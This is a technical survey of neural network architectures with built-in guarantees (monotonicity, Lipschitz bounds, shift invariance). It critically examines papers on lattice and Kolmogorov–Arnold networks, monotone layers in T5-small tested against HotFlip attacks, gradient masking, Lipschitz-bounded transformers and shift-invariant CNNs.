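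Other designs get monotonicity from ordered numbers or from accumulation. A lattice network uses a look-up table, called a lattice, with an entry for each corner of a grid. The lattice is monotone in a feature if each entry is at least as large as its lower neighbor along that feature. Even the coarsest lattice has $2^D$ entries for $D$ features (268 million for the loan data), which Gupta and colleagues consider impractical for large input spaces. Deep lattice networks combine smaller lattices with adjustable one-feature curves. Runje and Shankaranarayana call them the most widely used method in practice. On COMPAS, their own network has 2,317 parameters, while the lattice network they compare it with has 31,403. A lattice covers only its own grid. Moving an outside value to the nearest edge preserves monotonicity, but it makes all values beyond that edge equivalent.

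Min-max networks take maximums and minimums of linear functions with non-negative weights, which are monotone for the same reason as before.

The design in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2019) uses a strictly positive function $g$, which can itself be an ordinary network with a positive output. As Tan explains, integrating $g$ gives a monotone function. With one input,

$$f(x)=f(0)+\int_0^x g(t)\,dt,$$

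so the slope at $x$ is $g(x)$, which is positive. This guarantee concerns the exact integral, but a program usually has to approximate it by evaluating $g$ at a limited number of points. If those points move as $x$ grows, the approximation can fall. For an extreme example, take $g(t)=e^{-t}$ and use only the midpoint of the interval. The program then computes $x e^{-x/2}$, which falls once $x$ exceeds 2. Using more points makes such errors smaller, but doesn't by itself rule them out.

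Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, build monotonicity into the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a newer kind of network that has an adjustable curve on each connection instead of a single weight. One can therefore plot how each connection transforms its input. The curves are splines, smooth curves made by adding up fixed bumps with adjustable coefficients. Such a spline is increasing if its coefficients are in increasing order. Krasnov and colleagues enforce this order by letting the first coefficient take any value and adding an exponential, which is always positive, to each coefficient to get the next. They multiply each spline by a positive weight and add a ReLU term with a positive weight. An earlier monotone version, MonoKAN, was monotone only for some parameter values and needed a correction step during training.

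Krasnov and colleagues claim monotonicity for every parameter value, but the argument about coefficients holds only on the interval covered by the spline's grid. Outside it, the usual basis functions drop to zero, so a spline that has risen to 1 by the end of the grid falls back to 0, and the ReLU term may be too small to offset the drop. Their definition of monotonicity covers only inputs between $-1$ and 1, and they list the fixed grid as a limitation. The same problem can arise in hidden layers. In their two-layer benchmark networks, the second layer's grid runs from $-3$ to 3, but the formula doesn't keep the first layer's outputs within that range. An implementation can prevent this by moving outside values to the edge of the grid or by extending the splines as rising straight lines, but anyone relying on the guarantee should check that it does one of these.

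### A limited slope plus a straight line

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, leave the signs of the weights free and limit how fast the output can change. They start with a network $g$ that satisfies

$$|g(x)-g(y)|\le\lambda\sum_i|x_i-y_i|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$. Such a function is called Lipschitz, and $\lambda$ is its Lipschitz constant. They then add a straight line in each monotone feature:

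$$f(x)=g(x)+\lambda\sum_{i\in I}x_i,$$

where $I$ is the set of monotone features. If those features rise by a total of $d$, $g$ can fall by at most $\lambda d$ while the added term rises by exactly $\lambda d$. The output therefore cannot fall. In terms of slopes, $g$ has a slope of at least $-\lambda$ in every feature and the straight line adds $\lambda$, so the slope of $f$ in a monotone feature is at least $-\lambda+\lambda=0$.

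The training program enforces the limit on $g$ by rescaling each weight matrix. For each matrix, it adds up the absolute values of each unit's outgoing weights and takes the largest sum. The rescaling keeps the product of these largest sums across all layers at or below $\lambda$. The activation functions must not have slopes above 1.

This design limits steepness, whereas the earlier ones restricted signs. The slope of $f$ lies between 0 and $2\lambda$ in a monotone feature and between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ in a free one. The network cannot learn a steeper relationship, so the developer must choose $\lambda$ or rescale the inputs to allow for the slopes the task needs. Flat relationships in a monotone feature are also hard to learn, because $g$ must fall at its maximum rate to cancel the straight line. ReLU networks with such limits fit these extremes poorly and cannot reproduce even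 $|x|$ when $\lambda=1$. Kitouni and colleagues therefore use an activation that preserves slopes by sorting the values of a group of units. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the architecture can approximate Lipschitz functions that are monotone in chosen inputs, and identifies weight initialization as something to improve.

The design came from the LHCb experiment at CERN, which has to decide in real time which particle collisions to record. Particles that travel unusually far before decaying might be evidence of new physics, but in the training simulations the most extreme distances came mainly from background events. An unconstrained network learned to reject candidates with those distances. This maximized the share of wanted events it kept in the training sample, but could also discard evidence of new physics. A monotone network cannot lower a candidate's score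 when only its distance increases. LHCb adopted the architecture as its main selection algorithm for the Run 3 data-taking period.

Kitouni and colleagues warn that requiring monotonicity in linked features can make the training problem poorly defined and give unwanted results. If $x_2=-x_1$ in all the training data, the guarantee still holds when one feature rises and the other stays fixed, but the data contain no examples of such a change.

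### The price in accuracy

The table compares several constructions on held-out data. The last row comes from Krasnov and colleagues, and the others come from *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. Lower is better in the Blog Feedback column, which shows root-mean-square error.

| Construction | COMPAS accuracy | Blog Feedback error | Loan default accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3% | 0.154 | 65.2% |
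| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 0.161 | 65.1% |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 0.163 | 64.9% |
| Three mixed activations | 69.2% | 0.154 | 65.3% |
| Limited slope plus a straight line | 69.3% | 0.160 | 65.4% |
| Activation chosen by the sign of the weight | 69.5% | 0.149 | 65.4% |
| Monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold network | 69.6% | 0.154 | 65.5% |

Most of these differences are too small to show which design is better. Runje and Shankaranarayana measured 67.3% on COMPAS for a network with non-negative weights, two points below the table's figure for the same kind of baseline, so tuning may matter more than the choice of construction. They also averaged the best five of ten runs for their own method, which makes its results look somewhat better.

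The table includes no unconstrained network, so it can't show how much requiring monotonicity increases error. For Blog Feedback, the unpenalized network of Monteiro and colleagues had an error of 0.139, lower than every entry here, though differences in data preparation could explain part of the gap. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* also reports that, in its one-input test, a monotone-by-construction network fitted the data less well than the network trained with the paper's method, although only the constructed network is proven monotone for all inputs.

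Monotonicity can also help, but one striking result in its favor is weak evidence. Krasnov and colleagues fitted monotone polynomials with six inputs and reported a median squared error of 0.05 for the monotone network and 16,063 for an unconstrained Kolmogorov–Arnold network. The polynomials take values between 0 and 1, so always predicting 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25. The unconstrained network must have failed badly in training, so the comparison shows little about the benefit of monotonicity over a network that trains properly.

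### What happens where data are missing

Kitouni and colleagues tested their design on inputs the training data did not cover. They sampled the curve $\log x$ with noise that grew with $x$, and removed all the data from one region, either beyond the last training point or between two groups of points. They repeated the test with different noise and trained each network from ten random starting points.

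The unconstrained networks fit the noise, so they fell in places where $\log x$ rises. Beyond the data, their direction depended largely on the last one or two points. The monotone networks never fell in any region, even where the last few noisy points trended strongly downward. This was certain in advance because the proof covers all real inputs. The experiment is useful because it shows how ordinary networks behave without that guarantee.

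In the regions missing from the data, the architecture guarantees that the network's output never decreases, but not that it is accurate. The networks used $\lambda=1$, so their slope could be anywhere from 0 to 2. Between $x=5$ and $x=10$, the true curve rises by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the data end at $x=5$, the guarantee allows the network to rise by anything from 0 to 10 over the same interval.

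Monotonicity helps more in a gap between data points. Suppose the data between $x=2$ and $x=4$ are missing and the network is correct at both ends, where $\log x$ is about 0.69 and 1.39. Monotonicity keeps both the network and the true curve between these values in the gap, so the error is at most about 0.69.

Such bounds become rare as the number of inputs grows, because they need one known point that is lower in every monotone feature and another that is higher in every one, with the free features unchanged. If a model has ten independent monotone features and no free ones, the chance that one of two random records is higher than the other in all ten is $2\times 2^{-10}$, or 1 in 512.

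### Bounds from opposite corners

Monotonicity also makes it easy to bound a network's output over a box of inputs. If a network is monotone in every input, its output is smallest at the lowest corner and largest at the highest corner, so two evaluations give the exact range. For a general network, finding this range is computationally hard.

Fingerhut and colleagues extend the idea to functions that rise and fall. Their network is the difference of two monotone networks,

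$$\Phi(x)=\Phi_+(x)-\Phi_-(x).$$

On a box with lowest corner $l$ and highest corner $u$, the first part is at least $\Phi_+(l)$ and the second is at most $\Phi_-(u)$. The same reasoning gives an upper limit, so

$$\Phi_+(l)-\Phi_-(u)\le\Phi(x)\le\Phi_+(u)-\Phi_-(l).$$

The hiring score has this form, with $\Phi_+=x_1$ and $\Phi_-=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1.8)$. On the unit square, the formula gives bounds of $-0.4$ and 1, while the true range is 0 to 1. The bounds are correct even though the score is not monotone, so this architecture guarantees bounds on the output but not monotonicity.

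Differences of monotone functions are very flexible. Krasnov and colleagues prove that any smooth function on the box from $-1$ to 1 in every input is the sum of an increasing and a decreasing function, which amounts to the same thing. One way to see this is to add a steep enough straight line in every input, which makes the function increasing, and then subtract the line again. They use this to show that a monotone network can keep the same grouping of a finite dataset as an unrestricted one if it has at most twice as many output features. (Their theorem assumes that the groups are ball-shaped, and does not show that training will find such a network.)

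The choice of the two parts affects how close the bounds are. Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x)=1-|x-1|$ on $[0,2]$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Its true range has width 1. One option is

$$\Phi_+(x)=x,\qquad \Phi_-(x)=2\max(x-1,0).$$

The lower bound is $0-2=-2$ and the upper bound is $2-0=2$, so the width is 4. A better option is

$$\Phi_+(x)=\min(x,1),\qquad \Phi_-(x)=\max(x-1,0),$$

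which gives bounds of $-1$ and 1 and a width of 2. No pair of monotone functions can do better. The width of the bounds equals the total rise of $\Phi_+$ plus the total rise of $\Phi_-$ over the box. Since $\Phi_-$ cannot fall, every rise in $f$ needs at least an equal rise in $\Phi_+$, and every fall in $f$ needs at least an equal rise in $\Phi_-$. Here $f$ rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the width is at least 2. With several inputs, the minimum width is the largest total change in $f$ along any sequence of points on which no input decreases. If $f$ is itself monotone, this equals its true range and the bounds can be exact.

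Because the width of the bounds has a simple formula, Fingerhut and colleagues add it to the training loss. This penalty is safer than one meant to enforce monotonicity, because if it fails on new inputs, the bounds there will be too wide but still correct.

They tested accuracy on a wavy one-input function, a pendulum and a pair of water tanks. Average $R^2$ was never more than 0.011 below that of an unconstrained network. Their claim of no sacrifice in accuracy is overstated. On the wavy function with four layers, $R^2$ fell from 0.9998 to 0.9895, so the unexplained share of the variation grew from 0.02% to about 1%.

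The next table shows the width of the bounds on the wavy function as a multiple of the range found by sampling, when the input could vary by 0.05 in either direction. All methods were applied to the same networks, without the width penalty. Zonotopes, CROWN and α-CROWN are existing methods that calculate bounds for general networks.

| Layers | Opposite corners | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
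| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |
| Relative time at 8 layers | 1 | 32 | 256 | 20,600 |

The corner method gives poor bounds for shallow networks and good bounds for deep ones. α-CROWN gives the closest bounds at every depth, but the corner method is always much faster. Interval bound propagation, a standard method that tracks a lower and an upper limit through each layer, gives exactly the same bounds as the corner method on these networks but took about ten times as long.

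The width penalty tightened the bounds. With three layers, a moderate penalty reduced the average multiple from 1.82 to 1.004 and left $R^2$ at about 0.99. A penalty 20 times stronger reduced the multiple to 1.000 but lowered $R^2$ to 0.94, and to 0.86 on the water tanks. Once the bounds match the range, narrowing them further requires flattening the function.

Fingerhut and colleagues also report that with 100 inputs their bounds were 1.17 times as wide as the sampled range, while zonotope bounds on an unconstrained network were 360 times as wide. That comparison is unreliable because at least one of the unconstrained networks had an $R^2$ below 0.9, and they exclude such cases from comparisons under their own rule. With 20 inputs, where the comparison meets their rule, the ratios were 1.07 and 1.77.

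They also built the two parts from the limited-slope networks of Kitouni and colleagues. On the wavy function, $R^2$ fell from 0.982 with four layers to 0.752 with eight. They did not tune the training settings for each architecture, so tuning might reduce this drop.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use corners to prove that a system stays safe over time. They look for a barrier certificate, a function that is low on all starting states, high on all unsafe ones, and never crosses a threshold in between as the system evolves. The certificate is a monotone network, and the system must be monotone too, so that a higher state or a larger disturbance never leads to a lower next state. The worst next state from any box of states then comes from its highest corner and the largest disturbance, so one simulator run can check the whole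 box. The method also requires that raising any part of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe, as with congestion on a road network. The method certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000.

The certificate network is monotone by construction, but Alavi and colleagues assume that the system it describes is also monotone, based on knowledge of the system's physics or structure. Their method does not check this assumption. If it is wrong, a box can contain a state that leads to danger even though the box's highest corner passed.

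## Guarantees that cover only some layers

In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues used non-negative weights to make one kind of layer in a language model monotone and left the other kinds unconstrained. They had in mind a property of the whole model, that more supporting evidence shouldn't weaken a conclusion and an added safety instruction shouldn't make the response more permissive. The constrained model resisted one attack far better than an ordinary model. But the proof of monotonicity covers only each constrained layer, and none of the tests measured the whole-model property.

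### Monotone feed-forward layers in T5-small

The model is T5-small, a transformer with about 60 million parameters. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of 512 numbers called its hidden state. Attention layers update each token's hidden state with information from other tokens. Feed-forward layers then transform each hidden state separately. T5-small has 12 feed-forward layers, which together hold about 24 million of the parameters. Six are in the encoder, which reads the input, and six are in the decoder, which writes the output.

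A single number in a hidden state usually has no clear meaning, so it would be arbitrary to require monotonicity in each of the 512. Cooper and colleagues instead pick $p$ directions that should correspond to meanings, such as how strict an instruction is, and make them the rows of a matrix $A$. Multiplying a hidden state $h$ by $A$ gives $p$ scores. One hidden state counts as at least as strong as another if none of its scores is lower. Each feed-forward layer then computes

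$$F(h)=h+A^{+}g(Ah),$$

where $g$ is a small network that is monotone by construction and $A^{+}$ is a matrix that turns scores back into a change of hidden state, with $AA^{+}=I$. The proof takes one line. Multiplying the update by $A$ gives

$$AF(h)=Ah+AA^{+}g(Ah)=Ah+g(Ah),$$

and both terms on the right never fall when the scores $Ah$ rise.

As a small example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the only score is their sum, so $A=(1\;\;1)$ and $A^{+}$ splits a change in score equally between the two numbers. Let $g(s)=\max(0,s)$. The state $(3,-1)$ has score 2 and becomes $(4,0)$, with score 4. The stronger state $(0,4)$ has score 4 and becomes $(2,6)$, with score 8. The scores stay in order, although the first number is lower in the stronger state both before and after the update.

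This guarantee covers every pair of hidden states, including pairs that no text would produce. Whether it means anything for language depends on $A$. Cooper and colleagues describe two ways to choose it. One is to collect pairs of prompts in a known order of strength, train a linear classifier (a probe) for each direction, and use its weights as a row of $A$. The other is to take the directions from existing classifiers. They don't report which method they used, what the directions were, or how many they used.

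The number of directions affects what the new layer can compute as well as how it can be interpreted. The layer takes only $p$ scores as input and can change the hidden state only within a $p$-dimensional space. With ten directions, for instance, it would leave the other 502 dimensions unchanged, making it much weaker than the layer it replaced, whether or not $g$ was monotone.

### How normalization and attention undo the order

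T5 rescales each hidden state before it enters an attention or feed-forward layer. It divides the state by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry, an operation that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of an earlier method. (T5 also multiplies each entry by a learned number, which doesn't affect the argument.) Take the hidden states $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and let the scores be the entries themselves. The second state is at least as high in both entries. The root mean square of the first is $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$ and that of the second is 1, so

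$$(1,0)\mapsto(1.41,\,0),\qquad(1,1)\mapsto(1,\,1).$$

The first entry falls from 1.41 to 1, although no input fell.

If two states have no negative entries, normalization preserves their order only when it gives both exactly the same output. This is because the squared entries always add up to the same total after normalization, so one entry can rise only if another falls.

Other choices of $A$ don't help. If there are fewer directions than entries, two hidden states can have identical scores but different lengths. Each then counts as at least as strong as the other, so a monotone layer must produce outputs with identical scores. Normalization divides the two states by different amounts, so any nonzero score they shared comes out different.

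A single feed-forward step can therefore fail to be monotone even if $g$ is monotone. In T5's standard layout, the layer receives the normalized state, and T5 adds the layer's output to the original state. If $g$ is ReLU and the scores are the entries of the normalized state, $(1,0)$ becomes $(2.41,0)$ and $(1,1)$ becomes $(2,2)$, so raising the second entry lowers the first output from 2.41 to 2.

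Attention breaks the order in another way. It computes a weighted average of values from different tokens, with weights that always add up to 1. Suppose a token attends equally to two others with values 4 and 0, so the average is 2. If raising the second token's hidden state increases its value to 1 and its weight to three quarters, the average falls to $0.25\times4+0.75\times1=1.75$, even though the hidden state and its value both increased.

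Cooper and colleagues deliberately left attention unconstrained because a language model has to handle words such as "not" and "except". They compare the design to monotone Boolean circuits, which may negate their inputs but nothing after that, so later steps cannot undo an earlier "true". The comparison fails because T5 has an attention layer before every feed-forward layer, not only at the input, and a circuit that may negate between any two layers can compute anything an ordinary circuit can.

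The paper acknowledges that its definition "does not assert global monotonicity of the full Transformer", but also says that strengthening information or constraints "cannot lead to regressions in meaning". Only the first statement is consistent with the proof. In addition, a stronger prompt contains different tokens, and usually more of them, and nothing guarantees that it produces higher scores at the first monotone layer.

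A direct test would take pairs of prompts in a known order of strength and count how often the output follows that order. The pairs used to train probes would suit this well if some were held out. Cooper and colleagues report no such test, so there is no measure of how often the model violates the property that motivated the work, with or without the constraint.

### What the experiments measured

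They did test summarization and resistance to attack. They fine-tuned two versions of the same pretrained T5-small, one with ordinary feed-forward layers and one with monotone layers, on about 150,000 examples that included dialogues and scientific abstracts. The table shows results on CNN and Daily Mail news articles kept out of training, with 200 articles used for ROUGE-L and 100 for the attack. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the same order in the model's summary.

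| Model | ROUGE-L | Attacks that succeeded | Average relative damage | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 26.6 | 69% | 21.3% | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary layers | 25.0 | 63% | 16.2% | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned, monotone layers | 24.2 | 19% | 5.2% | 0.14 |

Summary quality seems to fall only slightly with monotone layers. The 95% intervals for the two fine-tuned models overlap widely (23.6 to 26.4 and 22.7 to 25.6), and the scores on a second news dataset were 13.3 and 12.9. Prediction loss worsened more clearly, ending at 2.54 with monotone layers and 2.21 without. If this loss is the usual average per token, the monotone model gave the correct next token about 28% less probability (in the geometric mean). The claim of "lossless distillation" that Cooper and colleagues list among their contributions is too strong.

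The attack, HotFlip, uses the gradient of the loss to choose which tokens to replace, up to five per text. The drop from 63% to 19% is too large to be sampling noise, since with 100 examples the 95% intervals are roughly 53% to 72% and 13% to 28%. The abstract gives a drop from 69% to 19%, but 69% is the rate for the pretrained model without fine-tuning, so 63% is the fairer baseline.

The definition of success is less clear. The description of the experiment defines it as a fall of more than 10% in ROUGE-L, which would mean the summaries got worse. The results section defines it as a rise of more than 10% in loss, which can happen without changing the summary. The table's figures fit the second definition, because dividing the average rise in loss by the average relative damage gives about 2.2 for the ordinary model and 2.7 for the monotone one, which are plausible losses on unaltered text.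 A relative threshold slightly favors the monotone model, because its loss started higher and so has to rise further to count as a success. That explains only a little of the difference between the models, since the monotone model's absolute rise in loss was also much smaller, at 0.14 compared with 0.35.

Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two more random seeds and took the identical results as a sign of stability. But they reused the same trained models, and the attack as they describe it makes no random choices once the examples are fixed, so one would expect identical results. Retraining the models from several seeds would show whether the effect is repeatable. An appendix describes a plan to do this with five seeds, but the results come from one training run of each model.

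A second attack used a search for short token strings that would disrupt the model when placed before any text. It raised the loss by 0.73% for the monotone model, 0.89% for the ordinary one and 0.97% for the pretrained one. Cooper and colleagues rightly say that these effects are too small to support strong conclusions.

They list increased robustness to jailbreaks among their findings, but they did not test any jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. T5-small would be a poor subject for such a test because it is a summarizer without safety training, so it has no refusals to get around.

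It is also unclear whether monotonicity caused the improvement, although Cooper and colleagues write that their design isolates "monotonicity itself as a causal factor". They also discarded the pretrained feed-forward layers, started the new ones close to zero, forced every update through the directions in $A$, and gave the monotone model a longer warm-up in training. Any of these changes might have made the model less sensitive to individual tokens. The experiment lacks a control model with the same update $h+A^{+}g(Ah)$ but no restriction on the signs of the weights in $g$. If that model resisted the attack equally well, monotonicity would not explain the improvement.

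### Gradient masking as an alternative explanation

Cooper and colleagues attribute the result to weaker gradients. If the units in $g$ use an activation function that levels off for large inputs, a unit on the flat part has a gradient close to zero. Because the weights are non-negative, raising the scores further keeps the unit there. An attack that relies on gradients then has less information about how to change the input.

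This explanation has gaps. The paper doesn't report the activation function, and ReLU, which the original T5 uses, never levels off for large inputs. Replacing a token will usually raise some scores and lower others, but the argument covers only changes that lower no score. The monotone layer also cannot dampen a rise in the scores, because it computes $s+g(s)$ and $g$ never falls, so the output rises at least as much as $s$ does. At best, units that have leveled off stop adding to the rise.

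If gradients did become weaker, the model might really be less sensitive to its input, or its gradients might have stopped pointing to the changes that would hurt its performance, which is called gradient masking. For example, a unit that computes $\mathrm{sigmoid}(10x)$ has an output of almost exactly 1 at $x=1$ and a slope of about 0.00045. That slope implies that moving $x$ to $-1$ would lower the output by about 0.0009, but the output actually falls by 0.9999. Replacing a token is a similar jump, because no text lies between one token and another.

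Masking has misled researchers before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses for image classifiers from a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed without proof that they could withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. Attacks designed to get around this overcame six of them completely, leaving accuracy between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partially. More recently, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls masking one of the most common reasons defenses look effective but later fail, and finds that two existing tests would have exposed it in the defense it examined.

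Athalye and colleagues list five signs that masking is likely: attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them, random search finds failures that gradient attacks missed, allowing much larger changes doesn't help the attacker, a one-step attack beats a repeated one, and an attack doesn't always succeed even with no limit on the size of the change. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence that there is no masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a defense that passes all five checks even though its apparent robustness comes from masking.

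Cooper and colleagues report none of these checks for HotFlip. The attack ranks replacements by their gradients, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor would leave its choices unchanged. It does less damage only if the chosen replacements matter less or if the gradients rank them badly. Choosing replacements by measured loss instead of gradient could distinguish these cases. A test needing less computation would run the monotone model on the altered texts that succeeded against the ordinary one. Cooper and colleagues planned a transfer test of this kind for the universal strings, but their results don't include it.

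Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only T5-small, that they offer no formal certificate of robustness, and that monotonicity does not prevent all attacks. They posted the paper in February 2026, and no replication seems to have appeared since. The evidence so far is that one small model with redesigned feed-forward layers withstood one gradient-based attack better than one ordinary model.

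### Lipschitz bounds that cover every layer

A guarantee can also cover every layer but be too weak to use at the output. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with a proved upper limit $K$ on the Lipschitz constant, the measure of steepness used in Kitouni and colleagues' design. A chain of monotone layers is still monotone, but the Lipschitz limits of chained layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change give a limit of 1,024 for the whole chain.

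Newhouse and colleagues first had to replace the parts of a transformer that have no fixed limit. Standard attention has none over all possible inputs, so they scaled it down and bounded the size of the hidden states that enter it. They removed normalization, which can magnify a change enormously when the hidden state is close to zero. They also changed how each layer's result joins the hidden state. A transformer normally computes $x+\mathrm{block}(x)$, which can double a change even if the block itself never enlarges one. After 24 such steps the limit would be about 17 million. They used the weighted average

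$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x)$$

instead, where $N$ is the number of layers. This average enlarges nothing if the block enlarges nothing. Finally, they limited the size of every weight matrix after each training step.

The table shows some of their results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Proved limit $K$ | Accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation observed |
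|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary transformer) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |

The model with a limit of 10 correctly predicts only slightly more than half as many tokens as the ordinary transformer. Matching the ordinary transformer took four times as much text and a limit of $10^{264}$. That limit holds for every input, but it guarantees that the output changes by less than 1 only if the input changes by less than $10^{-264}$. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so a program using that arithmetic cannot represent two different inputs close enough together for the guarantee to be useful.

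The limit becomes so large because accurate models needed larger weights. In the last model, each weight matrix could have a norm (the most it can enlarge an input, on the scale that Newhouse and colleagues use) of up to 16. A feed-forward block with two such matrices has a limit of about 227, and the limits of successive layers multiply. The calculation assumes that every layer enlarges a change as much as it can and that the change always points in the worst direction for the next layer, which probably never happens. The largest activation that Newhouse and colleagues observed in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, so they suggest that the limit may be loose. But an observation from a sample of ordinary text cannot replace the proof. They leave tighter calculations to future work and name the limit's rapid growth with depth as a limitation.

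Small limits are more practical in small models. The researchers' transformer for Shakespeare text, with about two million parameters, had a limit below 2 and reached 60% accuracy. Of their two image classifiers that were about 45% accurate on unaltered images, the one with a limit of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under attack than the one with a limit of 7,618.8.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that multiplying the limits of individual layers usually gives an overly pessimistic result. One response is to avoid attention, as *LipNeXt* (2026) does for image classification, on the grounds that attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". *LipNeXt* scales certified models to billions of parameters and reports better certified robustness than earlier methods on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs.

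Text raises a further problem, because a Lipschitz limit needs a measure of distance and the usual one applies to lists of numbers. Newhouse and colleagues measure distance between the vectors that represent tokens. They cap the size of these vectors at 1, so replacing a token can change its vector by as much as 2, and the output of even the model with a limit of 10 could then change by as much as 20. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) recommends counting the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It describes a method called LipsLev that limits sensitivity to such edits, but for convolutional text classifiers, which have no attention.

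Other researchers have tried to combine guarantees for separate blocks by relying on an assumption. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces each block of a transformer with a simpler one and measures how far its output differs from the original on recorded inputs. A theorem, written in the proof language Lean, then bounds the error of the whole model. Later blocks can magnify earlier errors, so the bound depends on each block's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the block can enlarge a change in its input. If 24 blocks each contribute an error of 0.01 and none enlarges a change, the total error is at most 0.24. If each can double a change, the bound is about 168,000. *BlockCert* acknowledges that nobody can currently prove the no-enlargement case for real transformers over all inputs, and treats it as a modeling assumption. The theorem is sound, but the conclusion about the whole model depends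 on that assumption, and the measured errors apply only to inputs like the recorded ones.

### Convolutional networks and shifted images

Image classifiers are an older and better-studied example of networks in which only some layers have a property. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so if the image moves one pixel to the right, the layer's output moves with it. A network made only of such layers, followed by an average over all positions, would give the same answer wherever the object was, apart from effects at the edges. Most convolutional networks don't guarantee this, because they also shrink the image by keeping only some of the values.

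Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, applies max-pooling to the signal $[0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1]$. Taking the larger value in each successive pair gives $[0,1,0,1]$. If the signal is first shifted by one position, with the value that drops off one end reappearing at the other, the pairs change and the result is $[1,1,1,1]$. Taking the maximum at every position, so that the pairs overlap, gives $[0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1]$, which shifts with the input. The inconsistency therefore comes from the next step of max-pooling, which discards every second value.

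Zhang measured how closely each layer of VGG, a standard convolutional network, follows shifts of the input. Every layer before the first reduction in resolution followed them perfectly. After it, the property held only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each further reduction doubled that number. VGG has five reductions, so by the end the exact guarantee covers only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. On an image 224 pixels wide and high, that is one in 1,024 of the possible shifts. Zhang's test images were 32 pixels wide and the shifts wrapped around, so a 32-pixel shift returned the original image and the guarantee at the end of the network covered no actual shift.

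*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) studies VGG models that average over all positions at the end of the network, which makes them much less sensitive to shifts. Their accuracy still peaks when the shift matches the spacing of the pooling steps and drops for shifts in between.

Zhang's remedy blurs the values before discarding any. In the example, the two results become $[0.5,1,0.5,1]$ and $[0.75,0.75,0.75,0.75]$, which are closer but still different. In ResNet-50, another standard network, blurring raised the share of images that kept their label when shifted by up to 2.1 percentage points and slightly improved accuracy.

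Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, made the property exact by choosing which values to keep based on the content. In the example, a rule that keeps the set with the larger total would choose $[1,1,1,1]$ both before and after the shift. This works for shifts by whole pixels with wrap-around. For shifts by a fraction of a pixel, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, found that both the reductions and the activation functions break the property, and they redesigned both.

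In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) compared the two approaches in XCiT-Small, an image transformer. The middle columns of the table give the share of images that kept their label after a random wrap-around shift. The last two columns give accuracy when an adversary picks the worst shift, either from whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction or from shifts of up to three pixels in half-pixel steps.

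| Version | Accuracy | Same label, whole-pixel shift | Same label, half-pixel shift | Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel | Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Content decides which values to keep | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The three versions have almost the same ordinary test accuracy. The second has an exact guarantee for whole-pixel shifts, and even the worst such shift does not reduce its accuracy. The guarantee does not cover half-pixel shifts, which change 6% of its labels. The alias-free version does better on half-pixel shifts, even though it has no exact guarantee. Michaeli and Soudry kept an ordinary activation function in it after finding that the exact alternative reduced accuracy too much. It took 487 hours to train, compared with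 69 for the standard version.

When a camera moves, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and new content enters on the other, unlike in a wrap-around shift. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated this by moving a cropping window across a larger image. They tested an alias-free convolutional network that is fully consistent under wrap-around shifts. An adversary who could move the window by one pixel could change the network's internal representation of 11% of images, and one who could move it by up to nine pixels could do so for 45%.

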